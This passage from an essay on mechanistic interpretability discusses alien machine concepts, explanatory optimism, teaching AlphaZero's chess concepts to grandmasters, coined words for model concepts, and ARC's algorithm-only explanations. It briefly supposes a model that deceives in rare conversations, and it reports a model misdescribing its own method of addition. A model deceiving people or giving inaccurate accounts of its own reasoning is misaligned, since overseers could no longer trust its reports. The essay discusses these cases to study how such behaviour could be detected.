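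Not every higher-level explanation is mechanistic, though. The ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, and engineers can use it to make predictions without knowing that molecules exist. But it doesn't describe what the molecules do. Kinetic theory provides the mechanism by explaining pressure as the result of molecules hitting the walls of the container.

Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to properties such as honesty. Researchers can then strengthen or weaken a pattern to change how the model behaves. This intervenes on part of the network and can be useful without further understanding, but on its own it doesn't show how the network produces the pattern or how later layers use it. It could become part of a mechanistic explanation if researchers filled in those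 steps.

Working at a higher level also doesn't avoid one of Hendrycks and Hiscott's own objections. They argue that a compressed explanation loses the rare cases that no simple rule gets right, and that these are often the dangerous ones. This applies at least as much to a single pattern for honesty as to a detailed circuit. A model might be honest in nearly every conversation because of that pattern, but deceive someone in a rare one for an unrelated reason. Finding that reason could require studying the model's smaller parts again.

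## Whether people could understand the explanation

Researchers could find a network's mechanism and describe it correctly, and still nobody might understand the explanation. It might rely on concepts that people cannot acquire, or it might use only familiar concepts but have too many steps for anyone to take in.

### Alien concepts

Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the concepts a machine uses with those a person understands. The two sets overlap. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that many human chess concepts can be decoded from AlphaZero's activations, although the program was trained without any human games.

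Machine concepts that people don't already have may just be unfamiliar. Someone new to chess has no concept of a pin, but a teacher can explain it in minutes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore reserve the term "alien concept" for one that matters to a network's computation and that nobody can translate into human terms. If a network relied heavily on such concepts, researchers might locate its parts but never be able to say what those parts do.

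In practice it is hard to tell an alien concept from an unfamiliar one. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studies a transformer with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encode human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy falls to 50–65% in deeper layers. The paper describes the deeper representations as alien. That may be premature, because later layers have to produce a move and could drop facts about the board that they no longer need. Even if those layers contain new concepts, people might be able to learn them.

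### Explanatory optimism

Strong explanatory optimism is the view that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence "within some explanatory complexity class", while the weak form is that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi assume that people have enough time, concise explanations, memory devices and other tools.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that they offer no argument for the truth of either form of the principle. They also leave "explanatory complexity class" undefined. The principle would be trivially true if the class contained only networks that people can follow. If the class contained every possible network, it would include deliberately obfuscated ones, and few people would believe the principle. "Most" needs a definition too. They suggest that it could mean a share of the variation in behaviour, but by that measure a table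 of word statistics could count as an explanation of most of a language model.

The best-known case for optimism comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who argued in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that human understanding is universal in a similar way to computers. One computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. Likewise, Deutsch thinks another mind could surpass ours only in speed and memory, both of which we can extend with writing and computers. On this view, anything that people could not understand with any amount of time and help has no explanation.

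The weak point in Deutsch's argument is the step from computing to understanding. A person with enough time and paper could do every multiplication in a network by hand and still have no idea how it plays chess. His argument also requires that people can come to understand any explanation, and the universality of computers does not establish that.

### A trillion simple parts

Christiano hopes for an explanation with roughly a trillion parameters for a network with a trillion weights. Suppose each of its trillion parts were as simple as "this feature is active when the last digit is 5", with no alien concepts. Someone who read one part per second without a break would still need almost 32,000 years. A million people could share the reading and finish within 12 days, but each would have read only a millionth of the explanation.

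Deutsch could reply that the reader lacks only time and memory. This is a good reply if the parts form groups. Suppose every thousand parts work together as a unit that one line can describe, every thousand units form a larger unit that one line can describe, and so on. After four rounds of summarising, one line is left. To see how any one part contributes to the whole, a reader would have to read only about 4,000 lines, roughly the length of a few chapters of a technical manual.

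Whether a good summary exists depends on the network, however clever the reader is. For example, 40 yes-or-no features have about a trillion combinations. If the network's answer depends only on how many of the features are present, one sentence can replace a list of the answers for every combination. If the answers are all unrelated, the function is incompressible and nothing shorter can replace the list, but no network could be competent at such a function.

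The difficult case is in between. Suppose a task follows a billion unrelated rules, each covering about a thousand combinations. A network could learn each rule from a few examples and apply it to the rest, so it would have a real competence. Each rule could be simple, but reading them all at one per second would take about 32 years without sleep, and nobody could remember them.

Such a network would refute strong optimism if "understandable" means that one person can grasp the whole explanation in a lifetime, but it would not refute Deutsch's view, which allows for more time and better memory. Weak optimism could still be true on either reading if a few thousand of the rules handled most of the inputs that matter.

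What counts as a tool also matters. Notes and diagrams help a reader understand an explanation, whereas a program that processes the explanation and outputs a result does the reader's work for them. If we count that program as a memory aid, people can "understand" anything a computer can process, and the principle is no longer about people. Deutsch's argument makes it plausible that people could follow any given part of an explanation, but it gives much less reason to think they could always grasp the whole.

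Gauderis and colleagues accept that the complexity of an explanation depends on the reader's goals, prior knowledge and computing ability. They base their measure on the model's structure to avoid needing human judges. That makes the search for explanations easier to automate, but only a test with people can show whether anyone understands the explanations it finds.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

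In the main test so far, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for chess ideas that AlphaZero uses and people do not, and tried to teach these ideas to some of the world's best players (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*).

They treated a concept as a direction in the space of AlphaZero's activations. AlphaZero chooses its moves by combining a network with a search through possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with ones it rejected, and looked for a direction v such that

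v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the activations t steps into the preferred continuation, and z⁻ₜ is the same for a rejected one. The inequality means that the concept is at least as strongly present at each step of the preferred continuation as at the same step of the rejected one. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Among the directions that satisfied the inequality, the method favoured those that involve few neurons. To find advanced ideas, the researchers used positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, ranked different moves as best.

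Two filters then removed most of the candidates. The first tested whether a concept could be taught to another program. The researchers took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, trained it on positions that illustrated the concept, and checked whether it then agreed with the full version more often in new positions of the same kind. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter tested novelty. A concept passed if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than patterns from human games could. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2 in every 100 of the original candidates.

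Four grandmasters who had each held a world championship title took part. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions of the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
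|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players went from solving 25% of the puzzles to solving 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

One of these concepts involves provoking a small weakness near the enemy king and exploiting it much later. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to tempt Black into advancing a pawn, then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster had wanted to put it. The purpose of the detour isn't obvious until a few moves later, when AlphaZero gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop, a trade that works only because the pawn has moved. The player who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles before the teaching and two of four afterwards, and called a related idea "not natural".

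The study is encouraging, but Schut and colleagues rightly call it a proof of concept. They report no control group of players who practised without AlphaZero's solutions or studied a random selection of its moves. As they acknowledge, the players may have learned simply to look for stranger moves than usual. When the researchers taught a program, they did include such a comparison. The version trained on a concept's positions learned more than one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but it also did better on random positions. So a concept's positions seem to teach good chess in general as well as the concept itself, and the same could be true for people.

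We also can't infer from the study what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, because the researchers considered only concepts that a single direction can represent and selected those that another program could learn. Many of the directions the method finds represent known ideas or fit only one position, so the discarded candidates were not necessarily concepts that people couldn't understand.

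The players also learned to use the concepts without having them explained. Schut and colleagues admit that it may be unclear exactly what the example positions have in common. A grandmaster who finds the right move more often has gained a skill, like Ryle's good chess player, but may still be unable to state the concept. Even a player who could state it would not know how AlphaZero's network computes it. The experiment is therefore evidence that some unfamiliar machine concepts are not alien, but it does not show that people understood a mechanism.

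### New words for machine concepts

If a machine concept has no name, people may need to invent one. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining words for machine concepts that people need to learn and human concepts that they want to teach machines. People already coin words when a concept becomes useful enough, as with "doomscroll".

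One objection is that a long description in ordinary words would be enough. Hewitt and colleagues agree that it might be, but compare relying on such descriptions to living without the word "house". Describing a house each time we wanted to mention one would be tedious, and we could not easily form words like "houseboat" or "courthouse".

They also answer people who would prefer a complete map of a model's circuits by pointing out that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of a small worm, *C. elegans*, and the map was not enough to understand the worm. This comparison is a little unfair, because a wiring diagram does not describe what each neuron does, whereas a full map of circuits would describe what each part does. But a good word does leave out detail, and a reader would need many such words to summarize a trillion parts.

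To create a word, the researchers add it to a language model's vocabulary and train only the list of numbers that represents it. In one experiment, they made a word for responses that the model Gemma rates highly. Gemma scored several of its own responses to each request, and the researchers trained the word on the best and worst of them. When asked for an extremely "good" response in this new sense, Gemma gave effusive answers that scored 3.8 out of 5 on average. Its answers averaged 3.2 when the request was for the opposite, and in one example it refused to provide a recipe for tiramisu. This gives people a hint of what Gemma rates highly, though the difference in scores is small.

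Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, later tested new words for seven simple properties, such as flattery and brevity. On average, adding the word to a request closed 92% of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the examples it had learned from. They then asked the model what each word meant, replaced the word with the model's description, and measured whether the description had the same effect. Long descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average, but the best single-word synonyms closed only 39%.

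One surprising synonym was "lack", which the model suggested for a word that produced one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average response shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The request also shortened responses from a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. No English speaker would guess that "lack" means "brief", but anyone can learn that these models treat it that way, as with the unfamiliar chess concepts. The test does not show why the models treat the word this way.

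Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) had more mixed results with another model, Mistral 7B, in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*. A new word for answers suitable for children closed 69% of the gap, compared with 86% for plain English instructions. When they combined it with a word for short answers, the figure fell to 23%. This is evidence against new words combining as freely as old ones, although Hewitt and colleagues had more success with combinations. Mistral also invented words, such as "Poornessily", which it defined as making things simple for everyone. The researchers suspect that this was a failed attempt to write the new word, so it is poor evidence of a hidden machine vocabulary.

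In both tests, people chose the concepts and the models learned them. Neither study tried the harder part of the proposal, in which people learn a concept that only the machine had. Hewitt and colleagues themselves point out that being able to refer to a concept is not the same as understanding it. People could have a new word that accurately labels a machine's concept and still not understand the concept.

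### Explanations only machines can use

ARC avoids the problem by not requiring that people understand its explanations. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC imagines writing an explanation in a formal language. The explanation might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, but an algorithm would use it to estimate what the network does. ARC contrasts this full, algorithmic understanding with the partial, human understanding that most interpretability researchers want.

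The Alignment Research Center does not think it safe to assume that people will be able to understand the most important structures inside a model. If a dangerous plan depended on a concept that people could not understand, a method that needed a human reader would fail when it was most needed. An algorithm could still use an explanation that people could not understand to estimate the risk of a rare catastrophe, or to detect when a model produces its usual kind of answer for an unusual reason.

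One can object that an explanation nobody understands explains nothing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe explanations as a means of understanding, and hold that someone understands a phenomenon when they grasp an accurate explanation of it. By that standard, ARC is trying to build a very good forecasting tool rather than an explanation. An engineer could use it to learn that a model has a one in a billion chance of causing a disaster without learning what could go wrong.

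The objection is right about what people would gain, but it does not show that there would be no explanation. Philosophers also use "explanation" for the real parts and causes that produce a phenomenon, whether or not anyone understands them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call such explanations ontic and require mechanistic interpretability to provide them. A correct account of a network's structure could be an explanation in this sense even if only an algorithm could use it. If ARC succeeded, that would then be strong evidence that explanations exist and that researchers can find them, but it would not settle whether people can understand them.

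People could also understand the algorithm without understanding the explanation it takes as input. Mathematicians trust proof-checking software, even on proofs with millions of lines, because they know how the software works. Similarly, researchers could study why ARC's estimator is reliable and test it on networks whose behaviour they already know. But someone would still have to decide what it should estimate. ARC plans to use its explanations for formally specified tasks, whereas a person who understood the network's mechanism might notice a danger that nobody had thought to specify.

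### Understanding an answer and understanding how a model found it

People can often understand what a model produces without understanding how the model produced it. One example is the invariant subspace problem. "Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?", published in Matemáticas y sus fronteras in December 2026, reports that Anthropic settled the problem on 2 December with a five-page paper signed by its model Claude. The problem concerns operators, which are rules for transforming a space. If we rotate ordinary space around a vertical axis, for example, every point on the axis stays on it, so the axis is an invariant subspace. Mathematicians had wanted to know for decades whether every operator of a certain standard kind, on a certain space with infinitely many dimensions, has an invariant subspace other than the zero point alone and the whole space. The five-page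 paper proves that the answer is no by constructing an operator with no other invariant subspace.

An internal Anthropic model found the argument, the company's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers. Mathematicians can read the five-page proof and see why the operator has the required property. But the proof does not describe the features and circuits that led the model to this construction instead of others, and those remain unexplained.

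Conversely, a programmer can understand completely how a program found a proof, even if nobody can take in the proof itself. This can happen when a short program tries every possibility and prints a proof millions of lines long. Alpöge used Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and so far people understand neither the proof as a whole nor the computation inside Claude that helped to find it.

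Readable results are therefore weak evidence for explanatory optimism, which is a claim about how the network works. They make it somewhat more likely that the model uses concepts people can share, since it expressed its conclusion in them. But the model may have reached its result by other means and translated it into human mathematics only at the end. Asking the model how it found the argument would not show which happened, because a model's account of its own method can be wrong. Claude 3.5 Haiku described the school method of addition after using a different one.
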